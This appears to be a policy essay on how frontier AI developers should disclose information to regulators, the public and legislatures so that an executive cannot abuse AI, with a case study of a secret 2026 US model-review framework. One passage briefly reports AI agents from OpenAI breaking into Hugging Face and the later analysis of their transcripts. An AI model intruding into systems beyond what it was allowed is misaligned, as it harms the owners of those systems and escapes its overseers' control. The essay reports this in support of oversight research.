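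The court left room for an exception. According to Ballotpedia, it said that not every office Congress creates necessarily has executive power, and gave the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, as an example. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the court voted 5–4 to keep Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook in her job while she fights her dismissal. The ABA Journal reported that Justice Thomas objected in dissent that the court had never before upheld an order stopping a president from removing an executive officer.

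Confidential reporting is most useful when a federal AI regulator can punish companies or shut down a model. Under these rulings, those are executive powers, so the president must be able to dismiss whoever holds them. An office that only collected and published reports might qualify for more protection from dismissal, but it would lack the power to act on them, which is one of the main reasons to prefer a regulator.

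The table applies the four questions to three existing regulators.

| Question | CAISI | Cal OES | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes its head? | The Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can dismiss | The governor, with the state senate's consent to the appointment | The European Commission |
| Who sets its budget? | Congress, though the department has some control over how CAISI spends it | The Legislature, subject to the governor's veto | The European Parliament and member governments, on the Commission's proposal |
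| Who can keep its findings secret? | The president and officials with power to classify | Cal OES itself, under the records exemption | The Commission, subject to EU law on access to documents |
| Who can order it to stop? | The commerce secretary or the president | The governor | The Commission |
| Whose abuse could it least resist? | The president's | The governor's | The Commission's |

CAISI meets almost none of the criteria for a check against a president. Congress controls CAISI's funding but cannot easily make CAISI spend it on an inquiry the president opposes. The *Slaughter* ruling made little difference to CAISI, because presidents could already dismiss a commerce secretary at will. NIST, which houses CAISI, says CAISI has renegotiated its agreements with some developers to reflect the secretary's directives.

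Reporting to Cal OES is a weak safeguard against a governor, who can dismiss its director, but a much stronger one against a president, who cannot. Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have sent incident reports to the attorney general, whom Californians elect separately, and would have required independent audits from 2030. Legislators dropped both provisions, according to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). Sending the reports to both offices would have added a reader whom the governor could not dismiss.

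SB 53 also gives the federal executive several ways to keep information from California. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", and an abusive administration would insist that its activity was lawful. The law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency, so the agency could require secrecy in the contract. Cal OES may also allow developers to follow an equivalent federal rule for reporting incidents, even if that rule requires no reports to California. These provisions may be reasonable when the federal government is honest, but in scenarios B and C they could leave it as the only recipient.

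The EU AI Office is furthest from the president's control. European commissioners may not take instructions from any national government, and the European Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission. The Commission is an executive, but it has no army or ordinary police force, so it would be poorly placed to stage a coup. The office's weakness in an American crisis is that it cannot search a US data centre and may know little about a model that the developer never sells in Europe.

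### How confidential reporting fails

A regulator that fails the check can still do good work for years. But if the executive abuses its power, confidential reporting can fail in four ways.

The executive may silence the regulator by dismissing its head, classifying a finding, or ordering staff not to discuss an inquiry, and some of these actions would be legal. Other officials may then lose their only source of information. The halt to CAISI's publications is a recent example of a regulator falling silent, though silence can have innocent causes. If Cal OES's first yearly report on incidents does not reach the Legislature in 2027, legislators will know to ask why, but if a developer's quarterly summary never reaches Cal OES, only Cal OES and the developer will know.

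The regulator may also ignore a report without anyone ordering it to. Its staff may be overworked, or afraid of the consequences of taking the report seriously. SB 53 requires Cal OES to review developers' incident reports but not to act on them, and it does not require anyone to review the quarterly summaries. Ignoring a report is harder to detect than silencing, because there is no order for a whistleblower to leak, and an official can always say that the report fell below the threshold.

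Selective enforcement is a more active kind of abuse. Suppose two companies report similar incidents, and one of them has refused to help the government monitor protesters. The regulator investigates that company and ignores the other. Every accusation it makes may be true, and a court that sees only that company's file would find nothing wrong. An anonymised yearly total would show two incidents without revealing that the regulator had pursued only one. If the incidents were public, the company under investigation could point to the other and ask why the regulator had treated them differently. Companies that expect such treatment may obey the government before it threatens them.

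Finally, a report may show the abuser which capabilities are worth having. A regulator has good reason to ask whether a model can find unknown software flaws or identify people from scattered data, but a leader who wants to spy on opponents could use the answers to choose tools for doing so. CAISI's arrangements make this easier than a written report would, since evaluators from across the government may take part in its tests, some of which can take place in classified settings. But the same arrangements help an honest government prepare for attacks, and it would lose that help if the tests ended. CAISI could share only whether a model is dangerous and keep the methods to itself, but a president could still order it to hand them over.

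## A worked case: the unpublished US framework for reviewing AI models

During 2026 the US executive set up a system for examining frontier models before their release and kept most of its rules secret. The case is a fair test of disclosure to the executive alone, because one branch of government collected the information, wrote the rules for using it, and chose who else could see those rules.

The evidence varies in quality. Some comes from official orders and signed letters. Much of the rest comes from unnamed officials in news reports, or from court filings by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that is suing the government over the secrecy and presents its own side.

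### Testing agreements and an executive order

In early May, the Commerce Department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let CAISI test their models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Later that month the department removed the details from its website without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

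The White House was meanwhile arguing over how much power to take. A draft executive order would have required developers to submit models for review 90 days before release. President Trump rejected it on May 21 because it "could dull America's edge on AI technology", The Next Web reported. On June 2 he signed a weaker version, Executive Order 14409, which makes review voluntary and states that nothing in it authorises a licensing system, according to a legal summary on Mondaq.

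One of the order's two main parts on frontier models requires agencies to develop classified tests of how well models can hack, and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic spying, decides when to share the results with developers and researchers.

The other part of the order calls for a voluntary framework. A developer would ask the government whether its model was covered, give the government up to 30 days of access before anyone else outside the company, and help choose "trusted partners" to receive the model next. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out that the order classifies the tests and the threshold but not the framework.

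A company may find it hard to decline. Mondaq's summary warns that staying out could bring national-security scrutiny and damage the company's reputation. Developers had also watched the administration try to punish Anthropic in a dispute with the Pentagon. A federal judge ruled those attempts unlawful in August, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026).

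### CAISI stops publishing

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* notes that the Journal relied on unnamed sources.

Despite the halt, CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in July. They found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. But a letter from Representative Ro Khanna, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), cites reports that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models left out findings on propaganda and censorship. Such an omission is harder to notice than a missing report because the published document looks complete.

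CAISI also kept losing its leaders. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took charge. Transformer reports that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months. Khanna's letter cites reports that the White House forced him out, while *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) says he resigned. The director of NIST took over temporarily.

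In November CAISI still had no permanent leader, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), which carried the same story, calls the unit by a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Next Web had reported in August that the White House was dealing directly with developers about the framework. Unnamed sources in the November story said that officials had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office, which suggests that the White House was drawing the staff closer too. An informal arrangement like this would not appear on an organisation chart, so a legislator checking CAISI's independence on paper would miss it.

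Some results from British tests still became public. Transformer found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their new models listed several vulnerabilities that the British institute had discovered, but none from CAISI. The British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding, so secrecy may explain only part of the difference.

### Two models withdrawn at ninety minutes' notice

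On June 12 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, sent Anthropic a directive about its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply and suspended access worldwide as a result. It also alleges that the government had never before used this power to control access to an AI model.

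At first, Anthropic could restore access to Mythos 5 only for trusted partners that government agencies chose. According to the complaint, neither the partners' names nor the reasons for choosing them are public. The bureau lifted all the controls on June 30.

There may have been a good reason for the directive. *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the government worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the models returned. But outsiders had little information to judge the decision by.

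CAISI apparently had little influence either. Transformer, relying partly on unnamed sources, reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the directive, and that Fall was briefed on the model's capabilities. The decision nevertheless came from a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. No law requires anyone in the government to listen to CAISI. If this account is right, the specialists had the relevant information but other people made the decision, which weakens one of the usual arguments for confidential reporting.

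In late June OpenAI agreed to limit its new models to partners the government had vetted. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) says the government requested this without issuing a public order. Such an agreement is harder to challenge than a directive because a rival or customer who loses access may not know the government was involved.

### GOLD EAGLE and the finished framework

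The executive order also called for a clearinghouse where companies and agencies could share newly discovered software flaws and coordinate repairs. The White House announced it as GOLD EAGLE on July 14. According to the complaint, the press release said that GOLD EAGLE had already begun receiving reports of flaws, but did not identify the participating companies, their terms or the programme's legal basis.

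Keeping an unrepaired flaw secret makes sense, but keeping the programme's rules secret is harder to defend. A company deciding whether to report a flaw would want to know whether an intelligence agency may exploit it before someone repairs it, and an attacker would gain little from knowing that rule.

Congress had a particular reason to ask, because it had to consider renewing a law that GOLD EAGLE relies on and, according to Protect Democracy, had not seen the programme's terms. The law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, protects companies from some legal risks when they share information about threats. Those protections were due to expire on September 30, and the memorandum quotes a senior official's warning that without renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged".

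On August 3 Axios reported that the framework for reviewing models was finished. An unnamed White House official accepted that it was unclassified, but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The Next Web reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. On August 4 White House staff went through the framework with selected companies. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that those companies agreed to it, while much of the industry still did not know which models it covered.

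According to leaked details in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), developers would keep covered models in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review. The memorandum, citing the same reporting, adds that the framework would restrict company employees' access to a model during the 30-day review and would exclude open-source models.

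If these reports are accurate, the logs are a safeguard, provided somebody outside the executive can read them. Involving several offices offers less protection than it appears to, because they all answer to the president. The limit on employees makes theft less likely, but it removes potential witnesses during the weeks when the government has a model that nobody else outside the company can use.

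### The records request

On August 7 Protect Democracy used the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) to ask four agencies for the framework's text, the names of the participants and the legal authority for the programme. It made the same requests about GOLD EAGLE. It did not ask for the classified tests or thresholds.

The Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that coordinates cybersecurity policy, replied that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources", according to a declaration filed by Protect Democracy (2026). Protect Democracy sued on September 1, before any of the agencies had produced a document. Protect Democracy narrowed its request in a joint report to the court on September 15 to four categories: the framework's text, the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, the identities of the trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes.

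On October 30 the government withheld in full all 30 records it had found, a total of 60 pages. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted that the refusal came despite a September agreement between the two sides. However, narrowing a request settles what an agency must look for, and the agency can still claim that the law lets it withhold what it finds.

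The reply included an index describing each withheld record. The table is based on the account of that index in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

| Withheld record | Date in 2026 | Pages | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | July 31 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order, cited as the record of legal authority | May 24 | 7 | 5 |
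| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners the government had cleared | June 25 to September 17 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 protects classified national-security information. Exemption 3 applies when another law forbids disclosure, and here the government cited the 2015 information-sharing act. Exemption 4 covers confidential business information. Exemption 5 covers internal government communications, including legal advice and communications with the president.

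The first claim is hard to reconcile with what the official told Axios in August, because Exemption 1 protects only properly classified information. The official may have been mistaken, or the document may contain some classified passages. Officials may also have classified it later, since long-standing rules let them classify a document even after someone requests it. Whichever explanation is right, the executive decided whether its own rules were secret, and it appears to have given two different answers within three months.

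Exemption 5 is also difficult to apply here because it protects communications within the government, and White House staff had reportedly gone through the framework with companies. A court might still accept the claim, especially if the companies never received the document itself. Bot Mutiny wrote on November 6 that it had found no court ruling on any of these claims in the documents it reviewed.

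Even this refusal gave the public new information. The index shows that the government was clearing trusted partners by June 25, five weeks before the date on the framework, and was still doing so in mid-September. The only record it lists in the legal-authority category is a draft of the executive order containing discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. It lists nothing described as terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, although Protect Democracy had asked for them. The agencies produced the index because somebody sued. A confidential report to a regulator usually leaves outsiders with no such index, so they may not know there is anything to ask for.

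### Who learned what

The White House told some companies more about the framework than it apparently told most of Congress. The table shows what each group is known to have received by early November.

| Group | What it received | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Executive agencies | The framework, the classified tests, and early access to models | Varied by agency. CAISI had test results but little say over the June directive. |
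| Selected companies | A draft or briefing on the framework, and the names of partners cleared for their models | The threshold for coverage, unless officials chose to share it |
| Other companies | The executive order and press reports | The terms of review, and how to become a trusted partner |
| Congress | The executive order and press reports | The framework and its legal basis, according to Protect Democracy |
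| Courts | Protect Democracy's filings, based largely on press reports | The withheld records, unless a judge orders the agencies to produce them |
| States | The executive order and press reports | The federal rules that their own AI laws might duplicate or contradict |
| The public | The executive order, a press release, leaks, and later the index | The framework, the partners' names and the legal reasoning |

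The selected companies knew more about the framework than anyone else outside the government, but they had little reason to speak out. They needed the executive's cooperation to release their products, and knowing the rules gave them an advantage over competitors who had not seen them. They are therefore poor watchdogs against an executive acting alone (scenario B), and in scenario C they would be part of the plot.

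The federal framework's secrecy was a practical problem for states. According to the memorandum, one state legislature faced votes on AI standards at the end of its session without having seen it. California state senator Josh Becker gave a declaration supporting the lawsuit, according to Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026).

Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that nobody outside the process knew whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner. The European Union declined to comment, and Britain did not respond.

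### National-security reasons and objections from both parties

The government's October letter says that releasing the records "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". It also says that the trusted partners' names come from confidential customer lists that companies submitted for national-security purposes.

These reasons are stronger for some records than for others. A developer who knew the exact tests could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a foreign intelligence service could learn which hacking abilities worry the United States most. Attackers who knew the names of trusted partners would know where to look for an unreleased model. Publishing the number of partners, the kinds of organisation and the criteria for choosing them would carry much less risk and help outsiders notice favouritism.

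Disclosing which law allows the government to run the review would be of little use to a hacker, though lawyers' private advice may deserve protection. But the government claimed that it could not reasonably separate any part of the 60 pages for release. That is possible, but it is a strong claim about documents that include a framework offered to private companies.

Members of both parties have objected to parts of the secrecy. Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote in June to ask that CAISI be allowed to publish its research "to the extent possible". He praised the NSA's expertise and supported the administration's security aims, but argued that publishing findings helps American companies and researchers and warns businesses about unsafe Chinese models.

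Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, sent a letter in August. He asked why CAISI had lost its leaders, why the Commerce Department had removed the testing agreements from its website, and why CAISI had stopped publishing some findings. Neither letter includes a request for the framework itself, and the account of the halt in both comes from press reports. The letters show that a legislator can support strict security and still want more published.

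In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right urged the White House to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). In October, two Democratic senators asked what influence the industry had had on it (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

The most direct objection concerns the government's own conduct. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of AI companies, argued in the institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* that if governments were using potentially harmful capabilities, "we wouldn't know". Publishing the framework would only partly solve this. It would describe how officials are supposed to use their early access, but outsiders would still need the logs or a witness to learn what officials actually did.

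### A faster public account of the Hugging Face attack

While the government was keeping its framework private, OpenAI had to explain how its models had broken into Hugging Face in July. On August 26 it published a 37-page technical report on what happened, why its safeguards failed and what it planned to change. METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis the same day, using about 1,300 transcripts of the AI agents' work. According to the complaint, this was roughly six weeks after the incident.

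Protect Democracy uses the comparison to argue that detailed disclosure can be quick and safe. It adds that outside researchers cannot tell whether the government's review tests for the failure that OpenAI described, or whether their own proposed fixes conflict with federal requirements. Researchers may therefore duplicate the government's work, or miss a problem that each side assumes the other is handling.

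The comparison has limits. OpenAI was explaining a past incident that was already public, and it limited what METR and Redwood could examine. The government was protecting a review still in use, and publishing the tests would have made them easier to cheat. But the OpenAI reports show that an organisation can explain a serious security failure in detail without waiting months, which makes it harder to believe that every sentence of a seven-page framework had to stay secret.

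### Why outsiders cannot judge the motive

A government might have done everything described here because it was acting in good faith and in a hurry to deal with models that could hack, or because it wanted to reward friendly companies or keep powerful AI for its own use.

The case indicates that the executive could quieten its own testing agency and tell selected companies about rules it withheld from the public, all without a new law from Congress. A disclosure rule that relies on such an agency to inform everyone else can fail even when no one plans to abuse power. Nothing in the public record shows that officials used AI to seize power or attack their opponents, and no court has found that withholding these records was unlawful.

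## Publishing to everyone

When a developer posts a document on its website, judges, opposition politicians, reporters and the developer's own staff can all read it without an official's permission. But publication can help stop an abuse of power only if people act on what they read, and an abusive executive branch can try to prevent that at several points.

### How a published fact can restrain an executive

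If a developer publishes the fact that a national police force has started using its unreleased model, the disclosure can help only if somebody notices it. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic published a 319-page system card, a document describing a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The next day, Willison (2026) drew attention on his weblog to a passage Jonathon Ready had picked out, about limits Anthropic had placed on the model's help with building rival frontier models. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* explains that the model's performance would drop without warning when a separate program detected such a request. Outside readers found the passage within a day, but this depends on expert readers and a press free to repeat what they find.

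The fact then has to become common knowledge, meaning that people know that others know it too, as in Singh's account of coups. If an official briefs forty legislators in separate meetings, each may learn the same thing without knowing what the others heard. After a front-page story, each can assume the others know. That matters because objecting alone is much more dangerous than objecting together. Opponents can agree on a vote, a lawsuit or a strike, and a nervous official can expect others to join in. For this to work, people on different sides need to share at least some news sources. They also need to make plans without the executive listening, which AI surveillance would make harder.

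Publication also helps officials, soldiers and company staff refuse improper orders. They can point to the published rule that an order breaks, and their colleagues will recognise the rule. Refusals will matter less as AI replaces the people who could refuse, so publication helps most before that happens.

A judge can issue an order within days if somebody has the right to sue, but the order only works if the executive obeys it. Voters may have to wait years for an election, which must still be fair. If the news comes out after a leader has secured control of the army, courts and voters may be unable to do much.

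Finally, no single official can recall a published document if somebody has kept a copy. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) tried to collect every public version of twelve AI developers' safety frameworks. Zhu had to get fourteen files from the Internet Archive, a nonprofit that saves copies of web pages, and could not retrieve three versions at all. Developers had also changed the text of nine files while keeping the same web address or version label. A law that requires publication should therefore also require developers to send dated copies to archives that neither they nor the government control.

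### Kokotajlo's argument against secrecy

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, used to think that openness about advanced AI was bad for humanity. He feared it would intensify a race that the most reckless competitor might win. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, published in April 2025, explains why he changed his mind. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task.

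Kokotajlo guessed that companies typically announced a new capability three to nine months after they first had it. He expected AGI projects to stay secret longer, because their leaders would fear a public backlash, faster competitors and a government shutdown. Only a few dozen people would then be checking whether the most powerful systems were trustworthy.

His explanation of why company leaders would tell the White House is especially relevant to scenario C, where the company and the executive act together. If they hid the project from the president, a whistleblower could alert him and he might shut it down. If they told him early and said secrecy was necessary to keep the technology from China, he would see the whistleblower as a traitor. The White House could then help discredit that person, and probably no other part of the government could stop the project without the president's approval.

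Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result of such secrecy is AI that its overseers wrongly believe to be safe. He also worries that if the AI does obey them, a tiny group will have unprecedented power. Even well-intentioned people might misuse it, for instance to avoid a trial for their earlier reckless decisions.

Kokotajlo proposes that companies publish their best internal test results once their models reach certain scores. They would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to their internal models, and publish their reasons for believing those models are safe. Employees could criticise those reasons in public without asking permission. Companies would not release the weights. Kokotajlo admits that the same few people would still make the decisions, and he is less confident in these proposals than in his case against secrecy.

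### Replies from security and competition

In *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, Mahmood (2026) calls new AI model releases "national security events" because the latest systems can uncover thousands of flaws in infrastructure that people thought was secure. On this view, publishing what a model can do also informs enemies. Kokotajlo replies that China's government will probably find out anyway. He notes that Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did, and he expects company leaders and the executive branch to exaggerate the dangers of openness.

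A reader replying to *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* objected that the Manhattan Project is only one case and is weak evidence about commercial rivals. US companies probably do not spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the United States, so publishing internal results could show competitors which research to pursue and help them raise money for it. Another reply suggested that investors and people in the industry mostly know what is happening already, while everyone else can dismiss it as hype because they have no credible source.

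A more troubling reply was that a government that learned about AGI would take control of it and subvert any democratic process the developers tried to set up for deciding what the AI should do. This is a good reason not to wait until the AI is powerful enough to replace the people who might resist.

The security argument supports keeping some facts secret, but it does not show that the people keeping them are trustworthy. In *Locked Down*, Leicht believes governments will inevitably restrict access to advanced AI for security reasons, but still warns against trusting them blindly.

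### What developers publish now

Publication can do little if the reports are uninformative. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 items of information about how they build their main model, what it can do, and who uses it. A company got one point for each item it disclosed adequately. Two researchers scored each item independently and agreed 89% of the time, and companies could contest their scores. The average score was 41. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

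The average had been 58 a year earlier, but the two figures are not directly comparable because 55 of the 100 items were new and the researchers had made others stricter. Other evidence points to a decline. OpenAI, for example, named its supplier of computing power in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary of the same research, adds that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%.

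Outsiders would need some of the missing information to catch an abusive executive branch. One item in the index covers a company's five largest government contracts for its model. It belongs to a group of items about the model's users and effects, on which companies averaged only 29%. Another item covers whether anyone gets special access to the model. Only Amazon and IBM disclosed this, along with rough numbers of users in government and elsewhere.

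The index covers the companies' main models as of May 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so it mostly measures what companies publish voluntarily. It also measures whether a company answered, so a false answer could earn a point.

### Help for rivals and attackers

A fact that seems harmless alone may reveal more when combined with others. Google told Wan and colleagues that it would not publish exact figures for training compute because competitors could combine them with a model's size, design and training data to work out its methods. Anyone adding an item to a disclosure law therefore has to consider what is already public.

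Companies may also overstate the danger of publishing. Eight of the 13 companies described how they protect their models from theft, including Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for withholding other information. IBM published that its model cost about $10 million to build, though rivals probably have less to learn from a model that cheap than from a frontier one.

Public reports can also lower standards. Charnock and colleagues warn that a company might point to a competitor's weaker internal rules as an excuse for not improving its own.

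### Vague and legalistic reports

A company can publish a long report that contains very little information. In the index, 12 of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only two supplied the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat them. Only four tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out. Anthropic answered 27 of the 100 items by saying that the information was proprietary.

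*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological dangers, describes two ways results can mislead. A developer may report that a model scored "above human average" without saying whether the humans were experts or beginners. Or it may test the model only with its safeguards on, which makes the model look less dangerous than it would be if somebody bypassed them.

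A legal duty to report can encourage vague wording. A false statement can lead to a lawsuit, so a company's lawyers have good reason to prefer wording that nobody could prove false. A law can reduce this problem by requiring specific facts in a fixed form, such as a number of users or a date, because a wrong number or date is easier to expose than a vague assurance.

Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because regulators and others could later use the written record against them. This is less reassuring in scenario C, where the regulator's superiors are part of the plot.

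### Selective publication

A company can also mislead readers by announcing good news and leaving out the rest. Zhu traced 710 commitments through successive versions of AI developers' safety frameworks and compared each change with the company's own account of it. Those accounts left out 30% of the material changes and covered another 34% only partly, for example by naming a group of commitments without explaining how it had changed.

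About 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Companies did not clearly identify 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. The difference could be deliberate, or companies may find new promises more interesting to write about. An AI model did the first round of coding, Zhu reviewed about a third of it, and no second person coded independently, so the exact percentages are less certain than the general pattern.

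SB 53 requires developers to justify material changes to their frameworks, but Zhu points out that a justification does not have to list every change. Anthropic also publishes a marked-up copy, which shows every change, with each revision of its main safety policy. For the revision that Zhu checked, the marked-up copy showed all five material changes, while two of them were unclear or missing in the company's written summaries.

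### Showing an abuser what to seize

Publishing a model's abilities may make a government want to control it. *Dawn of the “national security” tier of AI*, a May 2026 blog post, discusses a New York Times story that the White House was considering vetting models before release. According to the post, the story gave the widely reported hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos as the immediate cause.

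Publishing information about an AI model would inform an abusive president, but so would a confidential report to a regulator. To keep the information from the president, the developer would have to hide it from both the regulator and the public, which would help the company's own leaders if they were the abusers. If the developer publishes, everyone else at least learns what the president might want. The developer can still withhold details that would help someone take the model, such as where its weights are and who can copy them.

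### Why a right to request is not enough

A duty to publish requires a developer to release certain facts by a set date, even if nobody asks for them. Under FOIA, somebody must first guess that a record exists and request it, and then an agency must find it and decide whether to release it.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* (September 2026), Adam Marshall, a lawyer who has litigated Freedom of Information Act requests for journalists for more than a decade, describes how slow the process has become. People filed a record 1.7 million requests in the 2025 financial year, a million more than a decade earlier, and the backlog was also a record. A simple request to the Department of Education took 171 days on average. Marshall writes that many reporters have stopped using the law for anything with a shorter deadline than a book.

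If a reporter asked about the government's 30-day early access to a model on the first day of that access, and the answer took 171 days, it would arrive more than four months after the access ended. Education Department figures may not apply to a security agency, but a request about a secret programme is unlikely to be simpler to answer.

Marshall thinks AI could safely help agencies with routine work, such as removing duplicate documents, but that automating the central decisions about a request would be much riskier. Even with faster processing, the executive would still choose where to look and which exemptions to claim, as it did when it withheld the framework. A notice that the developer publishes automatically does not depend on those choices.

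Records requests are still useful because agencies hold records that developers never see, such as instructions to agency staff. A public notice can make a request more effective by identifying the relevant agency and dates.

### A model notice

Zvi's blog post *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* describes the Commerce Department deciding who would get access to the most powerful AI model while it fought the intelligence agencies over who should be in charge. Outsiders should not have to rely on leaks to learn which agency got access.

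*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) includes an option to announce that an outside review of an AI developer took place, giving the developer's name and the review's purpose and dates, but no findings. A developer could publish a similar notice within seven days of giving a government agency access to an unreleased model. The table shows an example for an invented company and agency.

| Field | Published entry | What the developer leaves out |
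|---|---|---|
| Developer | Northfield AI | Names of staff |
| Agency | Office of Public Order, Interior Department | Names of officials |
| Model | N-7, unreleased | Its size, design and test scores |
| Dates of access | March 3 to April 2, 2027 | Nothing |
| Purpose | Testing | The tests and any flaws they reveal |
| Government users | 1 to 5 | Their names and login details |
| Where the model runs | The company's computers | Their location and network |
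| Safeguards | Reduced | Which safeguards, and how to remove them |
| Legal basis | Voluntary agreement of February 26, 2027 | Prices and trade secrets |
| Usage logs | Kept by the company. Nobody outside the company and the executive may read them. | What triggers an alert |
| Changes since the last notice | None: this is the first notice | Nothing |
| Entries withheld | None | Nothing |

The agency would choose the purpose from a fixed list: testing, defending computer systems, operations abroad, operations inside the country, or "other" with an explanation. If the agency did not answer in time, the developer would write "agency gave no purpose" and publish the notice, so that an official could not block it by failing to reply.

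An attacker would still learn from a public notice that a valuable model exists and that a particular agency can use it, and rivals would learn that a release might be close. These are real drawbacks, but the notice does not help anyone find the computers or log in to them. If naming an intelligence agency would expose a current operation, the developer could name only the parent department and send the rest in confidence to legislators or a court.

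Readers of this notice might wonder why a public-order office was testing an AI model instead of the government's specialists, and why the office needed reduced safeguards. They would also know that no more than five officials had access and that no outside body could read the logs. The explanation could be innocent, such as a small trial before the agency decided whether to buy the model. But a legislator could ask the agency to explain, and a reporter could request the February agreement by date.

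The developer would have to publish an update listing each change if the access continued after April 2 or if its purpose changed from testing to operations inside the country. If no update appeared, company employees who knew that the officials were still using the model would know the public notice was wrong. They could warn others, although a secrecy order might forbid the company itself to publish a correction.

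Readers still could not tell what the officials asked the model to do. Northfield could check its logs to see whether the use was really "testing". If the agency ran its own copy of the model, even the developer might not be able to tell. Exposing a lie would then require a witness inside the agency or an outsider with the power to inspect the agency's records.

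## Reporting to legislatures and their watchdogs

Some facts about government AI are too sensitive to publish, and the public cannot tell from a notice whether an agency is telling the truth. Someone outside the executive therefore needs to be able to read secret records and question the people who wrote them. Democracies usually give this job to the legislature. A president cannot dismiss its members, and some of them belong to a party that wants to replace him. The legislature is less independent in a parliamentary system such as Britain's, because the governing party normally controls it and the members independent of the executive are mostly in the opposition.

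### What a legislature can do with a report

A committee can question officials about a report, under oath if necessary, and issue a subpoena if they refuse to cooperate. *‘Lawyer up’* (Gioino 2026) notes that congressional subpoenas do not need the president's signature and that they reach private companies as well as officials.

Congress can also refuse to fund a programme, and one chamber is enough to block a spending bill. A law banning some use of AI is harder to pass, because a president who is abusing AI would presumably veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. In scenario B, where the executive acts alone, publicity and control over funding are therefore more useful than new laws, though the agency may already have bought its model by the next budget.

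Legislators can also make a report public. The Speech or Debate Clause of the US Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution and lawsuits over what they say in Congress. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read aloud from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting and put them in its record. The Supreme Court held the next year that the clause protected this but did not protect arranging for a private publisher to print them. A senator who reads out a secret AI report at a hearing is therefore much safer from prosecution than one who gives it to a reporter. The Senate could still punish the senator, and agencies might stop sharing secrets with the committee.

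Both chambers also have an official way to release classified material. Under the 1976 resolution that created the Senate Intelligence Committee, any committee member can request a vote on disclosure, and the committee must vote within five days. If it votes to release something the executive wants kept secret, the president has five days to object in writing. The committee can then take the question to the full Senate, which debates it in closed session and can overrule the president. The House has a similar rule.

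Congress thus does not need the president's permission, but it needs a majority at each stage, and legislators are often cautious. For example, *Review of Senator John D. Rockefeller’s Service on the Senate Select Committee* (Adler, Ekberg and colleagues, 2014) describes how, in 2003, the committee's leaders from both parties declined even to request declassification of a chapter from Congress's inquiry into the September 11 attacks. They thought releasing it might harm sources or ongoing investigations.

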